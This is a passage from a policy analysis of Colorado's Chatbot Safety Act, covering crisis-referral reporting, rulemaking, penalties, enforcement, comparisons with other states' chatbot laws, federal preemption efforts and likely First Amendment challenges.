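| C | 50% | 2% | 20,720 | 750 |

Service C misses five times as many people as the others but reports the most referrals. A newspaper that ranked the three services by number of referrals would put them in the wrong order.

It is also unclear what counts as one referral. If a panel appears 50 times to one person, the company could report 50 referrals or one. The House's text did not limit the count to users in Colorado, so one company might report a worldwide figure and another a state figure. The count also doesn't show whether anyone called the hotline.

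The number of referrals is still useful in some cases. A service with millions of users that reported no referrals would almost certainly have a broken protocol or no protocol. If referrals fell sharply from one year to the next but the number of users did not fall, the department would have good reason to ask what had changed.

The attorney general can make the reports much more informative without new legislation, because the fourth item on the list lets him ask for more information. The most useful additions would be the number of conversations, the share of known risky conversations that the system catches in tests, and how often users press the button to call or text. Companies would still be evaluating themselves, a weakness that EPIC and its allies pointed out in July. Testing every company's system on the same set of conversations would reduce that problem.

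### Why the first report may cover 2026

A company that files in July 2027 must count its referrals in "the preceding calendar year", which is 2026, but the duty to have a suicide protocol begins only on 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the first reports will cover a year in which Colorado did not require any referrals, and figures for the act's first year will not arrive until 2028.

The oddity probably comes from California's law on companion chatbots, which the sponsors have said they borrowed from. That law has a nearly identical list and the same starting date for reports, but its dates are consistent because its suicide protocol has applied since January 2026. Companies that the California law covers should already have a count for 2026, but others may not have kept one.

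The Colorado Department of Law says draft Rule 13 clarifies the scope, content and format of the annual report, and that the department wanted to avoid duplicating reports that other laws require. Its explanation does not mention the mismatch in dates. The department could largely solve this problem by using its power to request extra measures and asking for referrals from the first months of 2027 as well.

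### How the rules developed

The main steps in 2026, for the chatbot rules and the rules on automated decisions together, were:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| June | The department publishes a paper with questions for the public |
| 13 July | Informal comments close |
| 11 August | The department files its draft and opens formal comments |
| 4 September | Last day for comments that could influence a revised draft |
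| 6 October | The department issues the interim draft |
| 26 October | Public hearing |

The department circulated the revised draft about two weeks after its target date of 23 September, leaving 20 days before the hearing. Written comments were also due to close then, unless the hearing was extended.

The chatbot rules seem to have been the less contentious half of the package, at least for the Colorado Department of Law. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on any topic, but its long list of specific questions was entirely about the law on automated decisions. The list included no questions about how to count a referral or what "escalation" should mean.

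The rules were still a draft at the hearing, and the notice allowed for further changes afterwards. It is unclear whether the department has since adopted a final version. It must adopt some of the rules on automated decisions by 1 January 2027. It has no such deadline for the chatbot rules but will probably finish both sets together. Colorado's rules normally take effect at least 20 days after the state publishes the final text, so the state would have to publish these by about 12 December for them to apply from 1 January.

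Companies must meet the act's duties from 1 January even if the rules are delayed, because the duties come from the statute. A delay would leave companies with less guidance on what phrases such as "technically feasible" require.

### What business and consumer groups asked for

Business groups mainly wanted more time. Commenting for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw asked that obligations under the rules begin at least 12 months after the department publishes the final version. Failing that, he wanted a grace period or staggered dates. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws.

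The request for more time is reasonable where the rules add work that companies could not have foreseen from the statute, such as keeping particular test records. It is less reasonable for the basic duties, which companies have known about since May. The attorney general cannot suspend a statute by rule, so a 12-month delay would apply only to requirements that the rules add.

The Chamber's other main request was for narrower rules that keep to the wording of the two laws. It also objected that the department had published no estimate of what the rules would cost businesses. Colorado lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis of proposed rules, but only within five days of their publication in the state register.

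The department addressed timing in the letter that accompanied the October draft, saying the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and "exercise appropriate discretion" while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind anyone, does not define "egregious" or "intentional" and gives businesses nothing to plan around. He asked the department to put the policy into the rules, along with a chance for companies to correct violations before facing a penalty.

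He is right that the promise is fragile, because Weiser's successor takes office in January, within weeks of the duties beginning, and can set different priorities. Parents also have reason to dislike the policy. Companies rarely intend a chatbot to send a child sexual messages, so an office that waited for intentional violations would not act on most of the failures that led to the law. On a more generous reading of the policy, a company that knew about its duties and made no effort to meet them by January would be violating the act intentionally, and the attorney general could start with such companies.

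EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay disagreed with the Chamber and filed joint comments calling for stronger rules under both laws. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams also testified at the hearing. The department has less freedom to grant such requests than to refuse them, because companies can challenge a rule in court if it goes beyond the statute.

### How large the penalty is

The February bill set a penalty of $1,000 per violation, according to the text published by the Colorado General Assembly. The House raised this to $5,000 and made each unlawful output a separate violation. Both versions applied "notwithstanding" the general penalty in the Consumer Protection Act, so the bill's figure replaced the general one.

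The best-supported figure for the signed act is the general penalty of up to $20,000 per violation. On the day the governor signed the bill, Healthier Colorado gave the penalty as $20,000, with no cap on the total, and cited the Consumer Protection Act as the basis. Two weeks earlier, it had put the penalty at $1,000 in a press release. That figure dated from February and the House had replaced it in April, so the release was probably out of date when it appeared.

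Official documents are consistent with the higher figure, although none of them states it. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff mentioned the $1,000 penalty in its March *HB 26-1263 Fiscal Note* (2026) and the $5,000 penalty in its May note. Its final note, written after the governor signed the bill, mentions no penalty, and neither does the official summary of the act. The most likely explanation is that senators deleted the special penalty. The Colorado General Assembly's amendment L.019 left the penalty alone, so the change must have come in another Senate amendment that week.

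Deleting a penalty clause looks like a favour to companies. Here it quadrupled the maximum, because the general penalty took over.

The general penalty applies because the act is in Part 17 of the Consumer Protection Act, and *Senate Bill 26-189*, the law on automated decisions, makes any violation of Part 17 a deceptive trade practice.

Senate Bill 26-189 replaces all of Part 17 on 1 January and gives a section unrelated to chatbots the number 6-1-1708, which the department also gives for the Chatbot Safety Act. A company could argue that the replacement displaced the chatbot section, or that "Part 17" in the enforcement provisions refers only to automated decisions. Neither argument is promising, because the legislature passed both laws in the same session and meant both to operate in 2027. A court would probably treat the clash as a numbering mistake.

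### One case under each version

The total penalty depends on the amount per violation and on what counts as one violation. For example, if a chatbot sends three unlawful outputs to each of 100 minors, there could be 300 violations if each output counts separately, or 100 if they are counted by minor.

| Version | Penalty per violation | If the whole failure is one violation | If each minor is one | If each output is one |
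| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February bill | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| House version | $5,000 | – | – | $1.5 million |
| Signed act | Up to $20,000 | $20,000 | $2 million | $6 million |

The House's version counted violations by output. Under the general penalty, each consumer or transaction involved is instead a separate violation. $2 million is therefore the more natural maximum under the signed act, unless the attorney general could persuade a court that every exchange with a chatbot is a transaction.

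The House's version would sometimes be harsher than the signed act. If the court counts violations by the number of minors, the House's version would cost a company more once each child had received more than four unlawful outputs. A child who used a companion app every night could receive dozens. The signed act's $20,000 penalty is also a maximum, and a judge can impose much less.

This example applies only if the outputs were unlawful. In most cases the attorney general would first have to show that the company's safeguards fell short, and then argue about how many violations that amounted to.

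Even $6 million is trivial for a company the size of Google, but a serious failure would probably affect more than 100 children. At $20,000 each, the maximum penalty for 50,000 affected minors would be $1 billion. A court can also order a company to change its product, and the fiscal notes on the earlier versions mention additional penalties for disobeying such an order. That may worry a large company more than the initial penalty.

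### Who can enforce the act

The attorney general enforces Part 17. District attorneys can bring other cases under the Consumer Protection Act, but probably cannot bring cases under Part 17. In March and May, legislative staff expected that district attorneys might receive some complaints about chatbots, but the final fiscal note leaves this out. Senate Bill 26-189 refers to the attorney general's "exclusive enforcement authority" over Part 17. A district attorney could argue that the most explicit wording covers only the sections on automated decisions, but would first face a dispute over whether they had authority to bring the case.

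Part 17 also covers automated decision systems. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a "developer or deployer" of such a system 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if he thinks correction is possible and the violation was neither knowing nor repeated. Chatbot operators have no such right, because the law defines both terms by reference to automated decisions. The attorney general could still choose to warn them first.

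From January 2028, the attorney general must tell legislators each year how many enforcement actions he has brought under Part 17. Because of the same wording, the required figures cover only developers and deployers, so legislators will have to ask how often the state has enforced the chatbot law.

### Whether the state can afford to enforce it

The department got no new money for the act. By comparison, Senate Bill 26-189 came with $46,190 and an assumption that the department would need two-fifths of an extra employee.

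Legislative staff expected the existing budget to cover the work because they assumed, optimistically, that operators would obey the law and that violations would lead to few new court cases. They stated this assumption in the March and May notes. The department would rank chatbot complaints against all other complaints about deceptive business practices and investigate as its resources allowed.

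This may be enough for simple violations. An investigator can open an app, claim to be 14 and see within an hour whether a notice appears. It is much harder to prove that a large company failed to take every technically feasible measure against sexual content. That could require internal test results, expert witnesses and years of litigation against a company with far more lawyers. The department has handled large cases before, including the one against Meta, and it can share costs with other states. But it will probably manage only a few big chatbot cases at a time, so it will need to choose its targets carefully.

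### What injured families can do

A family cannot sue a company for breaking the act, because Senate Bill 26-189 provides that nothing in Part 17 creates a new private right of action. Any civil penalty the attorney general wins goes to the state, so it would not compensate a child or a bereaved parent.

The law preserves existing rights and remedies, including those under product liability law and the Consumer Protection Act. A family could therefore still argue that a chatbot was a defective product, that the company was negligent, or that it deceived parents by advertising an unsafe app as suitable for children. The Montoyas sued before the act existed and obtained a settlement.

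Under Senate Bill 26-189, compliance with Part 17 is also not a defence to a claim under another law. This largely answers the Schotts' fear that the bill would shield companies from liability. A company that gave a suicidal user a hotline number, as the act requires, could not end a lawsuit just by proving it had done so. It could still tell a jury that it met the state's safety standard, and some jurors would find that persuasive.

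The act might help families who sue chatbot companies, though only indirectly. Until now, each family has had to persuade a court that the company owed its users a particular kind of care. A family's lawyer can now cite the act's requirement for a suicide protocol and argue that a reasonable company would have had one. The company would answer that the legislature deliberately left enforcement to the attorney general, and it is hard to predict how Colorado's courts would rule.

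### Whether families should be able to sue under the act

The case for a private right of action is partly that the department has no new money and cannot pursue every violation. Its priorities may also change with each election. Families have a stronger motive than any official to pursue their own case, and their lawyers can obtain internal documents that the annual reports will never contain. Companies may also take a law more seriously when anyone harmed by a violation can enforce it.

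The main argument against letting users sue is that it would invite weak claims. Many of the act's duties are technical, such as showing a notice every three hours. If any user could sue over a missing notice, lawyers could gather thousands of people who had suffered no harm and press a company to settle. A large company could absorb the cost more easily than a small one. Courts might also interpret "reasonable measures" differently, whereas a single enforcer can apply one policy. Companies afraid of lawsuits could also make chatbots worse for teenagers by blocking every conversation about sex or sadness.

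These objections are good reasons not to let everyone sue over every violation, but they are much weaker against a suit by the parents of a child who has died. The parents would still have to prove that the violation contributed to the death, which is the hardest part of the existing lawsuits. The legislature could allow suits only where a violation caused death or serious injury, and leave cases about missing notices to the attorney general.

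## How the law compares with other states' laws, and what could block it

State legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Colorado's act covers more kinds of chatbot than most of the bills that became law, but it could be blocked. The Trump administration and some members of Congress want to override state AI laws, and technology companies argue that laws of this kind violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

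### Six states' laws compared

All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues reviewed require companies to tell users they are talking to AI, and to have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide and referring the user to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws are similar partly because legislators copied one another and partly because Google, as NPR has described, worked on bills in several states.

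The table compares Colorado's act with the laws of four states that acted early and with Connecticut's, which takes a different approach to protecting minors.

| | Colorado | California | New York | Oregon | Washington | Connecticut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products covered | Public chatbots that mainly simulate conversation, with many exemptions | Companion chatbots | Companion chatbots | Companion chatbots | Companion chatbots | Chatbots that simulate conversation, with exceptions |
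| Knowledge of age | Company must estimate age, and its estimate counts as knowledge | Actual knowledge under the 2025 law; age checks under the 2026 requirements | Irrelevant, because the duties are the same for all ages | Knowledge or reason to believe | Knowledge, or a product aimed at minors | No duty to estimate age |
| Crisis duties | Referral, escalation, annual report | Referral, prevention of harmful replies, published protocol, annual report | Detection and referral | Referral, escalation, further help based on clinical practice | Detection and referral, including for eating disorders | Detection and referral |
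| Limits for minors | Sexual content, emotional dependence, unpredictable rewards | Sexual images and encouragement; from 2026, also limits on advertising and data | None in the law now in effect | Sexual content, emotional dependence, rewards | Sexual content, manipulative techniques | No companion chatbot that could foreseeably harm minors in listed ways |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $20,000 per violation | Injured users can sue | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue | Attorney general; injured users can sue | Probably the attorney general alone |

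California has passed two chatbot laws. One is Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 as part of a package of online safety laws (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership*, 2025). An injured user can seek at least $1,000 per violation plus lawyers' fees, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. The law's protections for children are fairly modest. The company must remind them every three hours that they are talking to AI, as TechInformed reports. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexual images and to stop the chatbot from telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. Unlike Colorado's act, Senate Bill 243 does not clearly cover written sexual role-play.

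The requirements California enacted in 2026 are much more demanding. They include documented risk assessments, age checks, a published child safety policy, restrictions on advertising and data, and default settings that only a parent can change, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. They grew out of a ballot initiative on chatbots that OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and media, proposed and then dropped in favour of ordinary legislation. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes two parallel bills that built on the proposal. A related bill, Senate Bill 1119, would have required companies to assess the risks to children every year and document how they reduced them, with a first deadline of 1 July 2027, according to the California Legislature.

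New York's current law has no special protections for minors, but the state's legislature voted unanimously in June 2026 to forbid companies to offer them companion chatbots. The bill, S 9051, would allow fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). It is unclear whether the governor has signed it. In September Tobey and colleagues still listed New York among the states without extra duties towards minors, which suggests the bill was not yet law.

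### Whether Colorado's law is the strongest

On 26 May 2026, Healthier Colorado (2026) predicted that Colorado would have "one of the strongest" laws of this kind in the country. Three days later, when the governor signed the bill, the group published *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026).

Colorado's law arguably goes further than other states' laws in three ways. It covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companions, although its exemptions narrow that coverage. Colorado and Georgia were the only states in the September review that required companies to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk of sexual content. Colorado's ban on posing as a professional also extends to lawyers and dietitians, while other states focus mostly on mental health.

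Some other states' laws go further than Colorado's on certain points. Connecticut forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Because a language model can write almost anything, this law, read strictly, could keep most companion chatbots away from teenagers. Colorado lets companies offer the same chatbots if they take the required measures. Washington requires companies to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, while Colorado specifically requires this only for minors.

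Which law is strongest depends partly on the case. If a 13-year-old gave a companion app a false birth date, Colorado's law would protect her better than Oregon's or Washington's, because it requires the company to look for signs that she is a child. If the app harmed her anyway, her family could sue under the chatbot statute in California, Oregon or Washington, but not in Colorado. Oregon's law offers the most to a suicidal adult who has ignored the first hotline number, because it requires that clinical expertise shape what the chatbot does next.

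The group's first description was therefore better. Even in May, Colorado's lack of a right to sue was a serious gap compared with California. California's 2026 requirements have since narrowed Colorado's lead on age checks and added duties, such as regular risk assessments, that Colorado's act does not clearly impose.

### The president's order and its exception for children

The first threat to the act is federal preemption, in which a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, but an order cannot override a state law by itself. Preemption normally requires an act of Congress, or a rule from an agency using power Congress gave it.

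The order instead puts pressure on states. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify laws it considers too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that six months later, states were regulating AI more. Many had given up on broad laws and turned to narrower subjects, such as how chatbots interact with children.

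The order has a limited exception for child safety. Trump told his advisers to recommend a national AI law that would override state laws, but not to recommend overriding lawful state protections for children. The exception applies to that recommendation and does not expressly stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, though the administration might find such a case politically awkward.

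An exception for child safety would also protect only part of Colorado's act. The limits on sexual content and emotional dependence for minors should qualify, but the suicide protocol, the AI notice and the ban on posing as a doctor apply to adults as well. If Congress copied the exception into a statute, a company could argue that Colorado may enforce those three duties only for children. If that argument succeeded, adults like Austin Gordon would lose the act's protection.

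### Colorado's other AI law and the xAI lawsuit

The Trump administration's first court action against a state AI law was in Colorado, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. It concerned a different law, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, which was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as those about jobs, housing and loans. That law required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care.

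Governor Polis signed its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Byte Back calls the new law narrower, with a focus on transparency. According to the Colorado Department of Law, developers of decision systems must give documentation to the businesses that use them, and those businesses must notify consumers and give them further information after an unfavourable decision. The law applies, for example, to a landlord whose software ranks prospective tenants. The Chatbot Safety Act, which the law firm Seyfarth describes as aimed at consumer-facing conversational services, would instead cover a company whose chatbot acts as a friend to a 14-year-old. The two laws are easy to confuse because the department has combined their rules in one package.

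xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued Attorney General Weiser over the 2024 law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case and alleged that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. None of these claims is about children, suicide or companion chatbots, and xAI filed the suit seven weeks before the chatbot bill became law.

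However, the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on 27 April with both sides' agreement, bars Weiser from enforcing the 2024 law, or "any legislation replacing or amending" it from that legislative session, and from opening investigations. The restriction covers all violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. xAI has 28 days after the department adopts its final rules to make that request.

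The restriction could last well into 2027. If the department adopted its rules on 15 December, xAI's request would be due by 12 January. If the judge then ruled on 1 May, the attorney general could not pursue violations from before 16 May, even after the restriction ended. The order would normally bind Weiser's successor too. The case was still pending on 8 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

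Senate Bill 26-189 clearly falls within the order because it replaced the 2024 law. The Chatbot Safety Act might fall within it on a very literal reading. The February chatbot bill, as published by the Colorado General Assembly, inserted its definitions into section 6-1-1701, which was part of the 2024 law. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) also cites both new laws as starting at that section. A company could argue that the chatbot act amended the 2024 law in the same session, and that the act's duties are unenforceable for now.

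The narrower reading is more convincing. The two sides agreed to the pause because they expected legislators to replace or amend the law that xAI was challenging, and the chatbot act did not change the duties in dispute. A judge would probably consider the agreement's purpose and conclude that it did not cover a separate subject, but no known ruling settles the point. xAI has a reason to raise the issue, since the chatbot act covers products like Grok. Before opening a chatbot investigation, Weiser or his successor could ask the court to clarify the order.

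### Bills in Congress

Congress could override Colorado's act, which the president's order cannot do. The effect of each federal proposal depends heavily on whether it lets states add their own requirements. Most of Colorado's act would survive a law that set a minimum standard and let states exceed it. A single national standard that states were forbidden to add to could invalidate even those Colorado duties that do not conflict with the federal law.

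Two federal drafts would override state AI laws directly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed in June. It would override state laws related to AI *development* for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Most of the chatbot act might therefore remain in force, because it regulates what a company offers to the public. A company might argue that it can prevent sexual or emotionally needy replies only by changing how it trains its model, so the duties to prevent them regulate development. That argument would be much weaker against a duty to display a notice or a hotline number.

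The other draft came from Senate negotiators in September. It would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In June, the White House had offered a similar exchange, saying it would support federal laws on children's online safety, age verification and digital replicas of people if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The value of such a deal to Colorado's parents would depend on whether the federal protections were at least as strong as the state ones they replaced.

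Other bills would create national rules for children. The House approved a package of online safety measures on 29 June, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee unanimously approved its own Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee advanced four proposals that day, on subjects including addictive design and chatbots, and that several senators have called the House package "toothless".

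Two Senate bills deal specifically with chatbots. Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a comprehensive federal framework. Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced the other bill in July. It would require safeguards for parents and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

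None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after Colorado's main duties begin, and any unfinished bills will expire then and have to be reintroduced. Congress could still pass one before then, because leaders sometimes attach unrelated measures to a large bill that has to pass, but Colorado companies would be unwise to plan on it.

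### Whether chatbot output is speech

Courts could also block the law under the First Amendment, even if Congress does not act. In its lawsuit, xAI argues that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). A ruling that accepted this argument would help companies challenge the chatbot act, even if the April order does not cover the act.

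Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. The most relevant ruling came in May 2025, in the lawsuit that Sewell Setzer's mother brought against Character.AI in Florida. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. She declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. A settlement in January 2026 ended the case before an appeals court could consider either point.

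The argument against First Amendment protection is that speech expresses somebody's meaning, and nobody at the company chose the words that the model sent to a particular child. The company can answer that its employees made expressive choices when they trained the model, much as an editor shapes a magazine without writing every article. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), treating a social network's selection of other people's posts as expressive. But it left open whether that selection is still expressive when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that AI might weaken the link to any human choice.

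Users' rights are probably the firmer basis for First Amendment protection. A person who asks a chatbot about religion or politics has an interest in reading the answer, whether or not the chatbot can mean what it says. If courts accept that, Colorado cannot avoid the First Amendment by calling a chatbot a product. It will have to defend each of the law's duties separately, and some will be much easier to defend than others.

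### Notices, referrals and reports

A law that makes a company say something limits its freedom of speech, but courts are fairly tolerant of requirements to state plain facts in a commercial setting. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may generally require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not too burdensome. NetChoice (2026) used much the same test when it asked the department to limit notices under Senate Bill 26-189 to factual and uncontroversial content.

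In November 2025 a federal judge in Denver blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to warn young users about social media's effects on their health. Scientists and companies dispute those effects, so the state was making companies present one side of a debate. The notice that a chatbot is AI is much easier to defend in court because nobody disputes it. So is a requirement to give the number of a crisis line, although a company could still object to making a referral in a conversation where it made no sense.

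The details of the disclosure rules could cause more legal trouble than the principle of requiring disclosure. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked a San Francisco rule that required health warnings to fill 20% of certain soda advertisements, because the city had not justified that size. The August draft's requirement that a permanent AI label match the largest text on the screen is open to the same objection. The department could fix this by requiring smaller lettering, without changing the statute.

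The annual reports are also a kind of compelled speech. In 2024 the appeals court that had blocked the soda warnings also ruled against a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports made them speak about controversial subjects. Requiring a company to explain why it treats some risky conversations differently might be easier to challenge than requiring a count of crisis referrals, which is more purely factual.

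### Limits on what a chatbot writes

Courts usually apply their most demanding test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Few laws pass this test, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling interest and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary.

Sexual material for minors is a partial exception. Since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), states have been able to keep minors away from sexual material that is obscene for their age, even if adults may have it. The exception should cover much of what Juliana Peralta's chatbots are said to have sent her. But it is narrower than Colorado's act, because material with serious value for minors, such as an honest explanation of sex for a 15-year-old, is not obscene for them. A court could preserve most of the act's duty on sexual material by reading it to exclude such explanations.

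The duty on emotional dependence is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. NetChoice calls it "a blatantly content-based standard", which is hard to dispute because a company has to read what a chatbot says to know whether the duty applies. Colorado would probably defend it by comparing a chatbot that encourages dependence to a defective product. The Supreme Court rejected a somewhat similar approach in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The studies California cited showed correlations between the games and aggression, and the Court wanted stronger evidence of harm. Research on emotional dependence on chatbots currently has the same weakness.

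A newer case from Colorado makes the defence harder. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with a therapist who challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning therapy that tries to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. She treated clients by talking with them, and the Court treated the ban, as applied to her, as a restriction on speech rather than on medical conduct. If a court has already accepted that a chatbot's sentences are speech, the ruling would make it difficult for Colorado to argue that they are only conduct.

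The state still has reasonable arguments. Unlike a video game, a chatbot can learn a child's fears and ask her to stay up talking, and the act requires reasonable measures rather than banning a type of product. NetChoice suggests limiting the duty to outputs that discourage a minor's real relationships, claim exclusivity or penalise the child for leaving. It calls these limits "conduct-based", though they all still depend on what the chatbot writes. Their main advantage is that they restrict less speech, which a court applying strict scrutiny would look for. The department's draft list of behaviours to test for is already close to these limits.

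The ban on unpredictable rewards should be easier to defend, because a feature like a prize wheel communicates very little. In September 2025, a federal appeals court in California refused to block most of the state's law on addictive social media feeds for minors, but it did block a provision on displaying the number of "likes". Even a rule about design can therefore fail if it targets particular information.

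### Age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the leading ruling on age checks, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is more forgiving than strict scrutiny, because the law burdened adults only incidentally while keeping minors from material they had no right to see.

That reasoning helps Colorado with sexual content, but most of what people ask a chatbot for is lawful for a child to read. NetChoice points to its victories over age-verification laws for social media in Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana, where judges found that such laws restricted access to ordinary speech. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

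Colorado's requirement is milder than those laws because it calls for an estimate of age rather than proof, and the act doesn't bar minors from chatbots or require a parent's consent. Requiring users to upload an identity document before asking any question would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, so the department has a constitutional reason, as well as a privacy reason, to keep less intrusive methods available.

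### What a challenge could achieve

It is unclear whether anyone has sued over the Chatbot Safety Act itself. NetChoice has the experience and arguments to sue, but its July letter asked for narrower rules and did not threaten to sue. It may prefer to wait for the final rules, which could soften the provisions it dislikes or give it something clearer to challenge in court.

A company or trade association that faces a credible threat of enforcement can ask a court to block a law before the state enforces it. Getting the whole act struck down would be difficult, however, because *Moody v. NetChoice* requires a challenger who attacks a law in all its applications to show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. That means examining how the act applies to homework helpers and voice assistants as well as to companion apps. A challenge by one company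 to one duty would be easier to win.

According to the Colorado General Assembly, the act also includes a clause stating that nothing in it authorises content moderation that is inconsistent with the US Constitution. Such a clause gives a judge a reason to read a provision narrowly, but it cannot save one that is plainly unconstitutional. Colorado law also generally lets the rest of a statute stand when a court strikes down a part that the legislature could have done without. If a court blocked the duty on emotional dependence, companies would most likely still have to show the AI notice and refer suicidal users to a crisis line.
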